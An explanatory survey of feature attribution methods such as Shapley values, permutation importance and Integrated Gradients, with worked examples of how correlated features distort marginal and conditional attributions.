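# Limits of feature attribution when inputs are correlated or have no natural groups

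## What is a feature attribution, and where does correlation enter it?

A feature attribution is a set of numbers that measure how much each input, or feature, of a predictive model contributed to the model's prediction. The model can be any function f that takes a list of features, such as a patient's age, weight and blood pressure, and returns a number, such as the probability of a heart attack within five years. When f is a short linear formula, its coefficients show what each feature does. Random forests, gradient boosting machines and neural networks often predict more accurately, but nobody can tell from their thousands of branches or weights why one patient scored high and another low. Over the past decade, researchers have proposed dozens of attribution methods for such models.

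An attribution can explain one prediction or the model as a whole. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining Individual Predictions When Features Are Dependent*, call these local and global explanations. A loan applicant who wants to know why a bank's model turned her down needs a local explanation, while a hospital that wants to know which measurements its model depends on most needs a global one. The two can differ because a feature that matters a lot across the population may contribute little to one person's score. Analysts often compute a global attribution for a feature by averaging the absolute values of its local attributions over a dataset. Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, describe this average as one of the two most common global summaries.

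Many methods compare the model's output with a feature present to its output with the feature absent. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) found in *Explaining by Removing* that 26 published methods are based on this comparison. Most models cannot run with an input missing, so the analyst has to simulate its absence. The 26 methods do this in 14 different ways, from replacing the feature with zero to retraining the model without it.

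Correlation, used loosely here to mean any dependence between features, matters when filling in the value of a deleted feature. If weight and blood pressure rise and fall together across patients, a patient's weight is partial evidence about her blood pressure. Someone who deletes the blood pressure but keeps the weight must decide whether to use that evidence when filling in the missing value. The decision makes no difference if the features are independent, but if they are correlated, it can change the size of an attribution, its sign, and whether a feature receives any credit at all.

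### Coalitions and the Shapley value

The most popular way to divide credit using such comparisons is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide winnings among cooperating players. When it is applied to a model, the features are the players and the prediction is the winnings. A coalition is a subset S of the features that the analyst treats as known, with the rest treated as absent. The value function v(S) is the model's expected output when only the features in S are known. So v(∅) is the average prediction, and v for the full set of features is f(x), the prediction for the case being explained.

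Imagine the features becoming known one at a time, in random order. Each one changes the expected output when it arrives, and its Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders. For a model with M features, the value of feature j is

φ_j = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain j, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is the change that j makes on joining S. The fraction is the share of the M! orders in which exactly the members of S come before j: they can arrange themselves in |S|! ways, and the features that come after j in (M − |S| − 1)! ways. With two features there are only two orders, and the formula shrinks to

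φ_1 = ½ [ v({1}) − v(∅) ] + ½ [ v({1,2}) − v({2}) ].

The number of coalitions doubles with every added feature, so software usually estimates the sum from a sample.

Four properties single this formula out.

- Efficiency: the attributions add up to the difference between this prediction and the average prediction.
- Symmetry: two features that make the same change to every coalition receive the same attribution.
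- Null player: a feature that never changes the value of any coalition receives zero.
- Linearity: if a value function is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs, so the attributions for the average of two models are the average of the two models' attributions.

Shapley proved that no other rule has all four properties. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the field by Sarpong and Commey (2026), sets out the argument. It starts with a simple game in which a fixed group T earns 1 if all its members are present and nothing otherwise. The null player property gives everyone outside T zero, and symmetry and efficiency together give each member of T an equal share of the 1. Every value function, measured from v(∅), is a weighted sum of such games, so linearity determines its attributions.

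However, the theorem only specifies how to divide the credit once someone has chosen v, the worth of each coalition. Two analysts who choose v differently can both compute exact Shapley values for the same model and patient, satisfy all four properties, and report different numbers.

### Two ways to fill in what is absent

Most of the disagreement concerns two value functions. The marginal value function keeps the known features at their actual values and fills in the absent ones without regard to them:

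v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

Here x_S stands for the actual values of the known features, and X_rest for the absent features of a randomly chosen record. To value the coalition "age = 70", an analyst takes the weight and blood pressure of a random patient of any age, attaches them to the age of 70, runs the model, and averages the output over many such draws. The conditional value function is

v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

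which is the average prediction among cases that share the known values. Now the analyst draws the weight and blood pressure from patients who are themselves 70. Many papers use other names: Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, call the marginal version "interventional", because it sets some features by force and breaks their link with the rest, and the conditional version "observational".

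The conditional and marginal functions are equal when the features are independent. The conditional function averages f over p(x_rest | x_S), the distribution of the absent features given the known ones. Under independence, this distribution is the same as p(x_rest), which the marginal function averages over. Sarpong and Commey write that the two functions agree only under independence. This is correct as a claim about all possible models, but too strong for any particular one. For a linear model, the two functions agree as long as the known features do not shift the expected values of the absent ones.

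Each version has a drawback when features are correlated. The marginal value function can require f to extrapolate to combinations of inputs unlike any in the training data. The conditional value function can give credit to a feature that f never uses, because that feature carries information about others that f does use. The null player property does not prevent this, because it guarantees zero credit only to features that never change v, and a feature that f never uses can still change the conditional v.

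Researchers have not settled on one version, and part of the confusion goes back to the paper that made Shapley values popular in machine learning. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) defined their SHAP values (short for "SHapley Additive exPlanations") with the conditional expectation, but assumed that features were independent when computing them. Their KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values for any model from a sample of coalitions, therefore fills in absent features from the marginal distribution. Recent papers disagree about which version is standard. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as the standard, while Whitehouse and colleagues report that the marginal version has come to dominate both research and the most common software. Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric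 Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, notes that recent releases of TreeSHAP, a fast algorithm for tree-based models, also default to the marginal version. Gnasso uses the conditional version, but holds that the two measure different quantities and that neither is better for every purpose. Given the software defaults, a published "SHAP value" with no further description is probably marginal.

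### An example with two independent features

Suppose a linear model predicts a field's wheat yield, in tonnes per hectare, from the season's rainfall in millimetres and the fertiliser dose in kilograms per hectare:

f = 1 + 0.01 × rainfall + 0.02 × fertiliser

The data come from a trial in which the researchers set the dose at random, so dose and rainfall are independent. Average rainfall is 300 mm and the average dose is 50 kg, which makes the average prediction 1 + 3 + 1 = 5 tonnes. One field received 400 mm of rain and 40 kg of fertiliser, and the model predicts 1 + 4 + 0.8 = 5.8 tonnes for it. The attributions have to add up to the extra 0.8 tonnes.

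| Known features | Calculation | v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 + 3 + 1 | 5.0 |
| Rainfall | 1 + 4 + 1 | 6.0 |
| Fertiliser | 1 + 3 + 0.8 | 4.8 |
| Both | 1 + 4 + 0.8 | 5.8 |

Rainfall adds 1.0 whether it becomes known first (from 5.0 to 6.0) or second (from 4.8 to 5.8), so its attribution is 1.0. Fertiliser subtracts 0.2 in either position, so its attribution is −0.2. The attributions sum to 0.8, as efficiency requires.

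The order made no difference here, and the reason holds for any linear model with independent features. When feature j joins a coalition, its actual value x_j takes the place of its mean, and nothing else in the formula moves. The change is β_j(x_j − mean of x_j), where β_j is the feature's coefficient, whichever features were known before. An average of identical changes is that same change:

φ_j = β_j (x_j − mean of x_j)

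Aas and colleagues prove this result, with the attributions added to the average prediction. Lundberg and Lee instead print the model's intercept as the starting point, which gives the right total only when the coefficient-weighted means of the features sum to zero. Chen and colleagues checked the independent case by simulation. For a model with coefficients 1, 2 and 3, features that average zero, and a case in which every feature equals 1, the conditional attributions were 1, 2 and 3, the same as the marginal ones. They also point out that the marginal version obeys the formula even when the features are correlated, because it does not account for the correlation.

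The conditional version does not. Suppose that the lottery ends and farmers choose the dose according to the rain, so that 400 mm always goes with 40 kg and the averages stay the same. *RelShap* (2026) works through a linear model with this kind of one-way dependence, where the first feature determines the second but the analyst has no rule for inferring the first from the second. Applied to the wheat field, its method infers the dose from rainfall, so the value of knowing rainfall alone drops from 6.0 to 5.8. The value of knowing the dose alone stays at 4.8, because the method still fills in rainfall with its average. Rainfall's attribution falls to 0.9 and fertiliser's moves to −0.1. Half of fertiliser's attribution has moved to rainfall, although the model, the field and the prediction have not changed.

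### Other methods and their versions of absence

Permutation importance is a global measure. Breiman (2001), in *Random Forests*, shuffled one feature's values across the data and recorded how much the model's error rose, so an "absent" feature has another record's value. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, extended the idea to any model and expressed importance as a ratio, so 2 means that shuffling the feature doubles the model's loss.

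Breiman had already encountered the effect of correlation in a diabetes dataset. The eighth variable ranked second in importance when measured by shuffling, but adding it to a forest built on the most important variable alone lowered the error only from 29.7 to 29.4 per cent. Breiman attributed this to the two variables carrying some of the same information. A forest picks two identical variables about equally often, so shuffling either one raises the error by about the same amount, even though a model that already has one of them gains nothing from the other.

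LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), is a local method. It switches off random parts of an input, runs the model on each altered copy, and fits a small linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. It switches off words in a text by deleting them, and patches of an image by painting them grey. For tables, as Covert and colleagues describe, LIME's software draws a replacement that differs from the original value. It draws each feature's replacement separately, so correlations between features don't affect the replacements.

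Gradient methods apply to models with a derivative, chiefly neural networks. The simplest takes the derivative of the output with respect to each feature, which measures the effect of a tiny change and doesn't treat any feature as absent. Integrated Gradients instead adds up the derivatives along a straight line from a reference input, called the baseline, to the actual input, so an absent feature is one set to its baseline value. Sarpong and Commey show how much attributions can depend on the baseline, using the model f = x_1 × x_2 at the point (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), each feature receives ½, but with a baseline of (1, 0), the second feature receives the full attribution of 1. A neutral baseline may not exist. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) gives a linear model of height, weight and gender in two equivalent forms, in which a baseline of zero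 has different meanings and so produces different attributions.

Across all these methods, an attribution for correlated inputs depends on two choices. One is how to fill in absent features: with a fixed value, with values from unrelated records, or with values that are likely given what is known. The other is what to count as one feature. LIME's grey patches contain many pixels, and the classifier itself may never handle a patch as a unit. Fisher and colleagues' measure lets the analyst shuffle several columns of a table together as one feature. Even when each feature is a single column, the choice of which columns to include affects the attributions. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, and computed conditional attributions twice, first for those four features and then with body mass index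 added. The model did not use body mass index, but it still received credit, and the importance of the other features fell.

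## What goes wrong when correlated features are changed independently?

Permutation importance and marginal attributions both run the model on spliced records, which take some values from one case and the rest from another. Spliced records resemble real ones when the features are independent, but when the features are correlated, a spliced record may be unlike any record in the data. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (Zhu and Apley, 2025) plots 100 records of two features with a correlation of 0.9. The points form a narrow diagonal band, because high values of one feature go with high values of the other. Shuffling the first feature moves many points into the upper-left and lower-right corners, which were empty before.

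Training does little to determine the model's predictions for feature combinations that are missing from the training data. A learning algorithm adjusts a model to fit the training records, and two models that fit them equally well can differ by any amount where there are no records. Predictions there depend on how that type of model extrapolates. Shuffling a feature gives these predictions the same weight as all the others. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model that uses both sex and pregnancy status. If the data has equal numbers of men and women, shuffling pregnancy status produces about as many pregnant men as pregnant women, and the importance score averages over both.

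When one feature is computed from others, nearly every spliced record is impossible. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) considers a model with two normally distributed features, X1 and X2, and a third feature, X3 = X1·X2. Suppose the case to explain is (1, 2, 2). To value the coalition of the first two features, the marginal value function keeps 1 and 2 and takes X3 from another record, where it might be −0.3. The model must then make a prediction for (1, 2, −0.3), although 1 times 2 is not −0.3. If X1 and X2 are independent with means of zero, all three pairwise correlations are zero, so an analyst who checked only the correlation coefficients would miss the dependence.

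Engineered features like this occur in practice. *Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes* (2026) describes telescope data in which one feature, a density, is the logarithm of an image's size divided by the product of its width and length. Shuffling any of these four columns breaks the equation and makes the model extrapolate far enough to matter.

### A simulation with known coefficients

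Researchers had noticed since the 2000s that permutation importance tends to favour correlated features. Hooker and Mentch, who later expanded their paper with Zhou as *Unrestricted Permutation Forces Extrapolation*, traced the effect to extrapolation. They generated data from a formula with ten features:

y = x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 + x5 + 0·x6 + 0.5·x7 + 0.8·x8 + 1.2·x9 + 1.5·x10 + noise

Every feature was uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so the coefficients give the correct order of importance, with x1 to x5 tied. The features were independent except for x1 and x2, which had a correlation of either 0 or 0.9. For each setting, Hooker and Mentch repeatedly drew 2,000 observations, trained a random forest, a small neural network and a linear regression, and ranked the features by permutation importance.

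With no correlation, all three kinds of model produced the correct order. With a correlation of 0.9, the forests and the neural networks ranked x1 and x2 above x3, x4 and x5, and often above x9, whose coefficient is larger. The linear regressions still had the order right. Hooker and Mentch prove why: in a linear model fitted by least squares, the expected importance of feature j is

2 β_j² Σ (x_ij − mean of x_j)²

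where the sum runs over the records i. Only the feature's own coefficient and spread appear in it. The true relationship here is also linear, so the fitted formula remains accurate in the empty corners. Correlation did harm only in combination with a flexible model.

In a variant where x1 and x2 had coefficients of 0.8, Hooker and Mentch increased the sample from 100 to 5,000 observations. This removed the bias when the correlation was weak but only reduced it when the correlation was strong. Under strong correlation, the pair's average rank, counting up from the least important feature, stayed at 5 or higher, although its coefficients put it at 4.

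### How a random forest extrapolates

Hooker and Mentch illustrate the mechanism with two features that have a correlation of 0.9 and a response that depends only on the first, y = x1 + noise, so the correct importance of x2 is zero. Each tree in a random forest splits the data on one feature at a time into small rectangular regions called leaves. For a new point, the tree predicts the average response of the training records in the same leaf. Because the algorithm picks each split from a random subset of the features, many splits use x2 as a stand-in for x1. This adds little error within the data, since a record with a high x2 nearly always has a high x1.

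If shuffling changes x2 from 0.9 to 0.1 in a record at (0.9, 0.9) with a response near 0.9, the new point, (0.9, 0.1), lies in a corner with no records. Every tree still has a leaf that covers this point and extends to the nearest records. In a tree that separated the records by x1, the leaf contains records with high values of both features, so the prediction stays near 0.9. In a tree that separated them by x2, the leaf contains records with low values of both, so the prediction drops towards 0.1. The forest averages its trees, so its prediction falls somewhere in between. The error rises, and x2 appears important although it has no effect on the response.

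Hooker and Mentch acknowledge that this does not fully explain the ten-feature simulation, where x1 and x2 both matter and both rise in the ranking. They add that the trees split more often on the two correlated features because they carry a stronger joint signal.

Neural networks can go wrong in a different way. When Hooker and Mentch trained 100 networks on such two-feature data, predictions varied much more across networks in the empty corners than inside the data. Shuffling moves records into those corners, which adds error and so inflates importance. However, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) did not see this inflation in their networks when they repeated the ten-feature simulation with other software in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*. Their forests again gave x1 and x2 too much importance, but their networks, which explained about 99 per cent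 of the variance in new data, gave the pair roughly the same importance as when the two features were independent.

An analyst can check a particular forest for extrapolation. Foote and Krizanc (2025), in *TRIP*, measure how far each shuffled record lies from the training records that share its leaves. They compare this distance with the distance after shuffling an added column of independent random numbers. In simulations with 500 records, features with a correlation of 0.75 clearly failed the test and had inflated importance. At a correlation of 0.25, importance was hardly inflated. The test also detected the dependence between the sine and cosine of a random angle, which are uncorrelated but completely dependent. It works poorly with many features, because all distances then become similar. With 50 to 150 records, it lost power as the number of features rose from 10 to 250, and gene expression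 datasets have thousands.

### Restricted permutation

Another approach is to shuffle a feature only among records with similar values for the other features. Zhu and Apley describe a version from 2008 that sorts the records into bins by the correlated features and shuffles within each bin. When there are many such features, the bins have to be wide to hold enough records, so shuffling within them again requires the model to extrapolate.

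Borgonovo and colleagues use regression instead of bins. To shuffle feature j, their algorithm takes four steps:

1. Convert every feature to normal scores, so that the lowest value becomes the lowest quantile of a standard normal distribution, and so on up to the highest.
2. Predict the score of feature j from the scores of the other features, and subtract the prediction from the actual score to get a residual.
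3. Shuffle the residuals across the records, and add each one to the prediction for its new record.
4. Convert the results back to the feature's original units.

If the feature is blood pressure, each patient keeps the value predicted from her weight and age but receives another patient's deviation from the prediction (the residual). Fisher and colleagues had already proposed shuffling residuals, but without the normal scores some of the new points still fall outside the data. Using normal scores keeps every value within its observed range. Borgonovo and colleagues prove that the new records follow the same distribution as the real ones if the features' dependence is a Gaussian copula, meaning that their normal scores are jointly normal. This is not guaranteed for other forms of dependence.

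They also try knockoffs, which statisticians developed for selecting features. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a feature, built so that swapping it with the original leaves the joint distribution of all the features and copies unchanged. *xplainfi* (2026), an R package, offers knockoffs and several other ways to draw realistic replacements. It also lets the analyst choose which other features a replacement has to fit. Choosing none gives ordinary permutation importance, and choosing all of them gives the fully conditional version. Every option except ordinary shuffling needs a second model of how the features depend on each other, and Sarpong and Commey point out that someone has to verify that model too.

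Restricted permutation removes extrapolation, but it also changes what the importance score measures. Borgonovo and colleagues computed the correct scores for the ten-feature simulation using the true formula, which is accurate everywhere and so has no extrapolation error. When x1 and x2 are independent, each scores 0.167. When their correlation is 0.9 and the permutation respects it, each scores 0.033. Since there was no extrapolation error to remove, this 80 per cent fall must come from the change in what is measured. Restricted permutation measures a feature's unique contribution, the part that the other features cannot supply. If x2 already reveals most of x1, a permutation that respects their correlation can change x1 only slightly.

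Zhu and Apley quantify this effect for a linear model with normally distributed features, where importance is proportional to β²(1 − ρ²), with β the feature's coefficient and ρ the correlation. A correlation of 0.9 reduces the score to 19 per cent of its original value, and the score approaches zero as ρ approaches 1. The order of the features can also change. In the simulation, x1 drops below x7, which scores 0.044 even though its coefficient is half as large as x1's.

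Hooker and Mentch call this underestimate the compensation effect, and they prove that it also occurs with retraining. In a linear model, deleting or shuffling a feature and then retraining gives approximately the same unique contribution. They still recommend these methods, along with removing correlated features in pairs to measure their joint contribution. Zhu and Apley consider the underestimate just as serious as extrapolation, because two strong features that nearly duplicate each other can both score lower than a weak third one. Someone choosing features by score might discard both strong ones.

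The two effects are hard to separate in real data. Hooker and Mentch trained a random forest to predict hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features. Temperature ranked high when they shuffled it and quite low when they retrained the forest after shuffling. Extrapolation may have raised the first rank, or compensation may have lowered the second, and we can't tell which from this comparison alone.

Zhu and Apley propose a measure that aims to avoid both. It moves a feature only across a narrow interval around its actual value, so the record stays close to the data, and then adds up the changes in prediction along paths through the data. In a linear model with standardised features, the measure equals β² whatever the correlation. Borgonovo and colleagues tested two indices based on similar small steps. One ranked the ten features wrongly. The other gave x1 and x2 the same importance as x3, x4 and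 x5, as their coefficients suggest. The values of both indices depend on how finely the analyst divides the feature's range.

### Errors in single predictions

Extrapolation can have a larger effect on local attributions. Borgonovo and colleagues trained three models on the Boston housing data, which has 506 records and 13 features. The most accurate on test data was a linear regression with an interaction term for every pair of features, which explained 92 per cent of the variance. For house 63, which had a market value of 8.8 (in thousands of dollars), the regression predicted 6.0, but the SHAP value of the property tax rate was 448.

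That number came from spliced records, some of which had predictions far outside the range of real house prices, including one of −1,000, or minus one million dollars. By efficiency, the attributions must still sum to the difference between 6.0 and the average prediction, so other features must have large negative attributions. Measuring accuracy on test data did not reveal the problem, because the test records came from the same distribution as the training records and contained none of these combinations.

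Permutation importance had the same problem in this model. The share of land zoned for large plots scored about 220, although the variance of house prices is only 84. Its score fell to 0.72 with restricted permutation but only to 54 with knockoffs, so two methods meant to solve the same problem can disagree widely.

The other two models were less affected. Restricting the permutation changed the random forest's scores much less than the regression's. The forest's predictions are averages of observed prices, so they cannot leave the observed range. The neural network's most important features were the same with and without the restriction, though ordinary shuffling gave its access-to-highways feature a score about 300 per cent higher than restricted shuffling did. In the ten-feature simulation, the forest failed and the linear regression did well, so no type of model is safe in general. Adding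 the interaction terms was enough to make linear regression the least reliable model instead of the most reliable.

*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) measured how often splicing leads to a wrong explanation. The paper used synthetic records with 20 features, all noisy readings of one hidden value, either 0 or 1. In 1 per cent of the records, the outliers, the first five features followed the opposite value instead. A model learned to detect the outliers with perfect accuracy, so a correct explanation of an outlier should give those five features the five largest attributions. Marginal Shapley values failed this test a quarter of the time when there was little noise, and two-thirds of the time when there was more. Conditional Shapley values failed far less often. Splicing a record of zeros with a record of ones creates a mixture that the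 model classifies as an outlier, so the marginal method created artificial outliers while trying to explain real ones. The task favours conditional attributions, because its outliers are defined as records that break the correlations.

### Three models that agree on all real data

Even without any wild predictions, marginal attributions depend on what a model does away from the data. Suppose that x1 always equals x2, perhaps because a table holds the same measurement twice, and that both have a mean of zero. Consider three models: x1, (x1 + x2)/2 and 2·x1 − x2. On every real record they return the same number, so no test on real data can tell them apart. At the point (1, 1) each predicts 1, and the average prediction v(∅) is 0. The marginal value function gives:

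| Model | v({1}) | v({2}) | v({1,2}) | Attributions of x1 and x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 and 0 |
| (x1 + x2)/2 | ½ | ½ | 1 | ½ and ½ |
| 2·x1 − x2 | 2 | −1 | 1 | 2 and −1 |

In the last model, x2 appears to lower the prediction by 1, although it has the same value as x1. More generally, the model a·x1 + (1 − a)·x2 fits the data equally well for any number a, and its attributions are a and 1 − a. Either attribution can therefore be arbitrarily large, as long as the two sum to 1.

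Frye and colleagues show how common it is for a family of different models to give the same output on real data. If n features vary in only d independent directions, they satisfy n − d equations, such as x1 − x2 = 0. Adding a multiple of the left-hand side of such an equation to any of the model's inputs changes the formula but not its output on real data, where the added quantity is always zero. For the model x1, adding x1 − x2 to its input gives 2·x1 − x2, and subtracting half of x1 − x2 gives (x1 + x2)/2. Conditional attributions are the same for every model in the family, in this case ½ and ½, because knowing either feature reveals the other. Defenders of marginal attributions reply that the three models are different functions and that an explanation of a function should reflect the difference.

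The correlation does not have to be perfect. If x1 and x2 each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.99, the models x1 and 2·x1 − x2 differ by x1 − x2, whose variance is 2(1 − 0.99) = 0.02. A little noise in the response is enough to hide a difference of that size, so training may produce either model. A regression on two nearly identical columns can easily produce a large positive coefficient on one and a large negative coefficient on the other. This may explain the Boston attributions, which reached 448 for the tax rate and about −400 for highway access.

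Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*, prove a general version of this result. Two models can make similar or even identical predictions on real data and still have dissimilar marginal attributions. They see a practical risk for companies that retrain their models periodically. US lenders, for example, have to tell rejected applicants the reasons for the decision, and a retrained model could reject the same applicant with the same score but produce different reasons. They propose explaining dependent features as a group. In the example above, the group would receive 1 under all three models.

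*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes a case where a model matches the true relationship exactly wherever there are data, but its Shapley values are very different from those of the true relationship. A model's builder can also deliberately distort the explanations by choosing how the model behaves away from the data.

### Gradient methods that follow a path

Integrated Gradients does not splice records. All the features move together along its straight line from the baseline b to the input x, and feature i receives

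(x_i − b_i) × ∫ ∂f/∂x_i dt

where the derivative is taken at the point b + t(x − b) and t runs from 0 to 1. The points along the line can still be unlike any real input. Niwarthana, Tan and Rajapakse (2026), in *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths*, studied a model that predicts Parkinson's disease from brain scans and 1,654 genetic variants. A person carries 0, 1 or 2 copies of each variant, and the model turns each count into a learned vector. A straight line between two people's vectors passes through combinations that nobody in the data has. The average size of the gradient along it was 2.81, compared with 1.12 along a path that went from one real participant's genotype to the next. The two paths ranked the variants quite differently, with a rank correlation of only 0.41.

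To see which ranking was better, Niwarthana and colleagues simulated people with 30 known causal variants and scored how well each method recovered them. A perfect score is 1, and chance is about 0.02. With 2,000 people and variants that interact, the path through real genotypes scored 0.57 and the straight line 0.31. When the variants' effects added up without interacting, the two scored nearly the same, at 0.62 and 0.61. With 200 people, close to the 217 in the Parkinson's data, the scores for interacting variants were only 0.19 and 0.11, too low for either ranking to identify individual variants reliably.

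Other researchers have changed the path in different ways. *Manifold Integrated Gradients* (2024) trains a generative model of images and follows the shortest path along the surface the model has learned. Salek and Enguehard (2025), in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, choose a path that avoids regions where the output changes steeply, which protects against erratic gradients but does not in itself keep the path near the data. *FRInGe* (2026) lists several further variants, including one that starts from a blurred copy of the image and gradually sharpens it.

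However, Integrated Gradients can produce the attributions 2 and −1 even when its path stays within the data. In the example with identical features, x1 equals x2 at every point on the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The derivatives of the model 2·x1 − x2 are 2 and −1 everywhere on that line, so Integrated Gradients gives the same attributions as the marginal Shapley value. The partial derivative with respect to x1 measures the effect of changing x1 while x2 is fixed, and even a tiny change like this leaves the data.

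In *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) split image classifiers' attributions into a part that points along the data and a part that points away from it. In all six of their datasets, Integrated Gradients had a larger share along the data than the raw gradient did, but a considerable part still pointed away. Training the classifiers to withstand small malicious changes to the images increased the share along the data, but high accuracy alone did not ensure a large share.

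## Does respecting the correlations give better attributions?

Conditional attributions avoid impossible records, but they can give credit to a feature whose value never changes the model's output. Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether that credit is a mistake or useful information.

### How much credit an unused feature receives

Take the model f = β1·x1 + β2·x2, where both features have a mean of 0, a variance of 1 and a correlation of ρ. If the features are jointly normal, the expected value of x2 given x1 is ρ·x1, and the expected value of x1 given x2 is ρ·x2. The conditional value function is then:

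| Known features | v(S) |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| x1 | β1·x1 + β2·ρ·x1 |
| x2 | β2·x2 + β1·ρ·x2 |
| Both | β1·x1 + β2·x2 |

If x1 becomes known first, it adds β1·x1 + β2·ρ·x1. If it becomes known second, it adds β1·x1 − β1·ρ·x2. Its Shapley value is the average of the two:

φ1 = β1·x1 + (ρ/2)(β2·x1 − β1·x2)

Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives this formula and the symmetric one for φ2. The term β1·x1 is the marginal attribution. The rest is a transfer between the two features that grows with the correlation and disappears when ρ is zero.

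Now suppose that β1 = 0 and β2 = 1, so the model ignores x1, and that ρ = 0.9. For a record with x1 = 1 and x2 = 1, the model predicts 1. The conditional attributions are 0.45 for x1 and 0.55 for x2, whereas the marginal attributions are 0 and 1. As ρ approaches 1, both conditional attributions approach 0.5.

In this model the unused feature, x1, receives 0.45·x1 whatever the value of x2. For a record with x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, the prediction is 0, which is the average, but the attributions are 0.45 for x1 and −0.45 for x2. Knowing x1 raises the expected output to 0.9, and then learning x2 lowers it back to 0.

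A feature that the model uses can also receive a conditional attribution of zero. For the model 0.9·x1 − 1.1·x2 and the record (1, 1), the conditional attribution of x1 is exactly zero, although its coefficient is 0.9. Learning x1 first lowers the expected output by 0.09, and learning it second raises the expected output by 0.09. *Null importance* (2026) warns about such cancellations, which arise because the Shapley value is an average. So neither a zero nor a nonzero conditional attribution shows whether the model uses a feature.

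### The case that this credit is an error

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for marginal attributions from four premises:

1. An attribution should measure how far each input is responsible for the output of f. Its subject is a calculation inside a computer.
2. In that calculation, the inputs cause the output. It doesn't matter whether weight affects blood pressure in real patients, because the program accepts any weight together with any blood pressure.
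3. To measure the effect of a cause, one has to set its value and leave everything else alone. Observing the value is not enough, because the observation also changes what one should expect of the other features.
4. When someone sets the known inputs and leaves the rest alone, the rest keep their ordinary joint distribution.

It follows that v(S) should be the marginal value function. Janzing and colleagues conclude that Lundberg and Lee's software was right and their theory was wrong, and that better approximations of the conditional expectation move the result further from the correct quantity.

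In one of their experiments on linear models, Janzing and colleagues generated 1,000 random models of three correlated features, gave the first feature a coefficient of zero, and measured the errors of both kinds of attribution, taking β_j(x_j − mean of x_j) as the correct answer. The marginal attributions had smaller errors. But that formula is the marginal attribution of a linear model, so the experiment could only measure how far the conditional attributions differ from the marginal ones, and the case for marginal attributions still depends on the paper's premises.

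Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, reach the same conclusion with a different argument. People who read an explanation care about f rather than v, so they restate the null player property in terms of f, requiring that a feature receive zero if changing it alone never changes f. Conditional attributions violate this axiom, which they call Dummy. They trained a lasso, a form of linear regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero, on data from 442 diabetes patients. The model used three of the ten features, but the other seven also received nonzero conditional attributions. Sundararajan and Najmi worry that if a fairness rule bans a feature, a nonzero conditional attribution could lead an auditor to conclude that a model uses the feature when it doesn't.

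Another of their examples concerns a feature that the model does use. The model is f = 100·x + y, and the data consist of three equally common records, with (x, y) equal to (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Raising y from 0 to 1 while x = 1 raises the prediction from 100 to 101. The marginal attribution of y also rises by 1, but its conditional attribution falls from about 16.1 to −7.9. Knowing that y is 1 makes x = 0 more likely, and x's coefficient is a hundred times as large, so the conditional attribution of y mostly reflects what y indicates about x. Someone who read it as the effect of y would get the direction wrong.

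Sundararajan and Najmi also object that conditional attributions break linearity, so the attributions for a forest need not be the average of those for its trees. This objection is weaker because they explain each component model using only the features it contains, but explain the combined model using all of them. Adding a feature to the explanation changes conditional attributions even when the model ignores that feature. Linearity holds if the analyst uses the same set of features to explain every model.

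Rozenfeld objects on causal grounds that, for two features, the conditional attribution equals the average of two causal accounts, one in which x1 influences x2 and one in which x2 influences x1. At least one of these is normally false, and both are false if a third factor drives the two features. Rozenfeld concludes that the conditional approach treats correlation as causation, while the marginal approach has only practical problems, such as poor extrapolation. The objection is decisive if attributions are supposed to measure causal effects. Someone who uses them to measure information can accept this averaging, because each feature is evidence about the other whatever the causal structure.

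### The case that this credit is informative

Frye and colleagues start from the fact that a deployed model receives only real cases. Two models that agree on every real case treat everyone identically, so if one is biased, the other is too. An explanation that finds bias in only one of them therefore depends on a difference that never affects anyone. Conditional attributions avoid this problem because they are the same for both models.

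A model's builder can exploit the difference. Suppose x1 is a person's sex and the other features together reveal it. The builder can replace x1 in the model's formula with an expression that computes sex from the other features. The new model doesn't use x1, so its marginal attribution for sex is zero, but its predictions are the same as before.

Frye and colleagues tested this on records of about 49,000 people from the 1994 US census. They trained a neural network to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Then they trained it further with a penalty for any change in its output when they switched only the recorded sex. The second network was as accurate as the first and made the same prediction for 98.5 per cent of people. Its marginal attribution for sex, averaged over the data, was zero. The conditional attributions were similar for the two networks and gave sex some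 credit in both.

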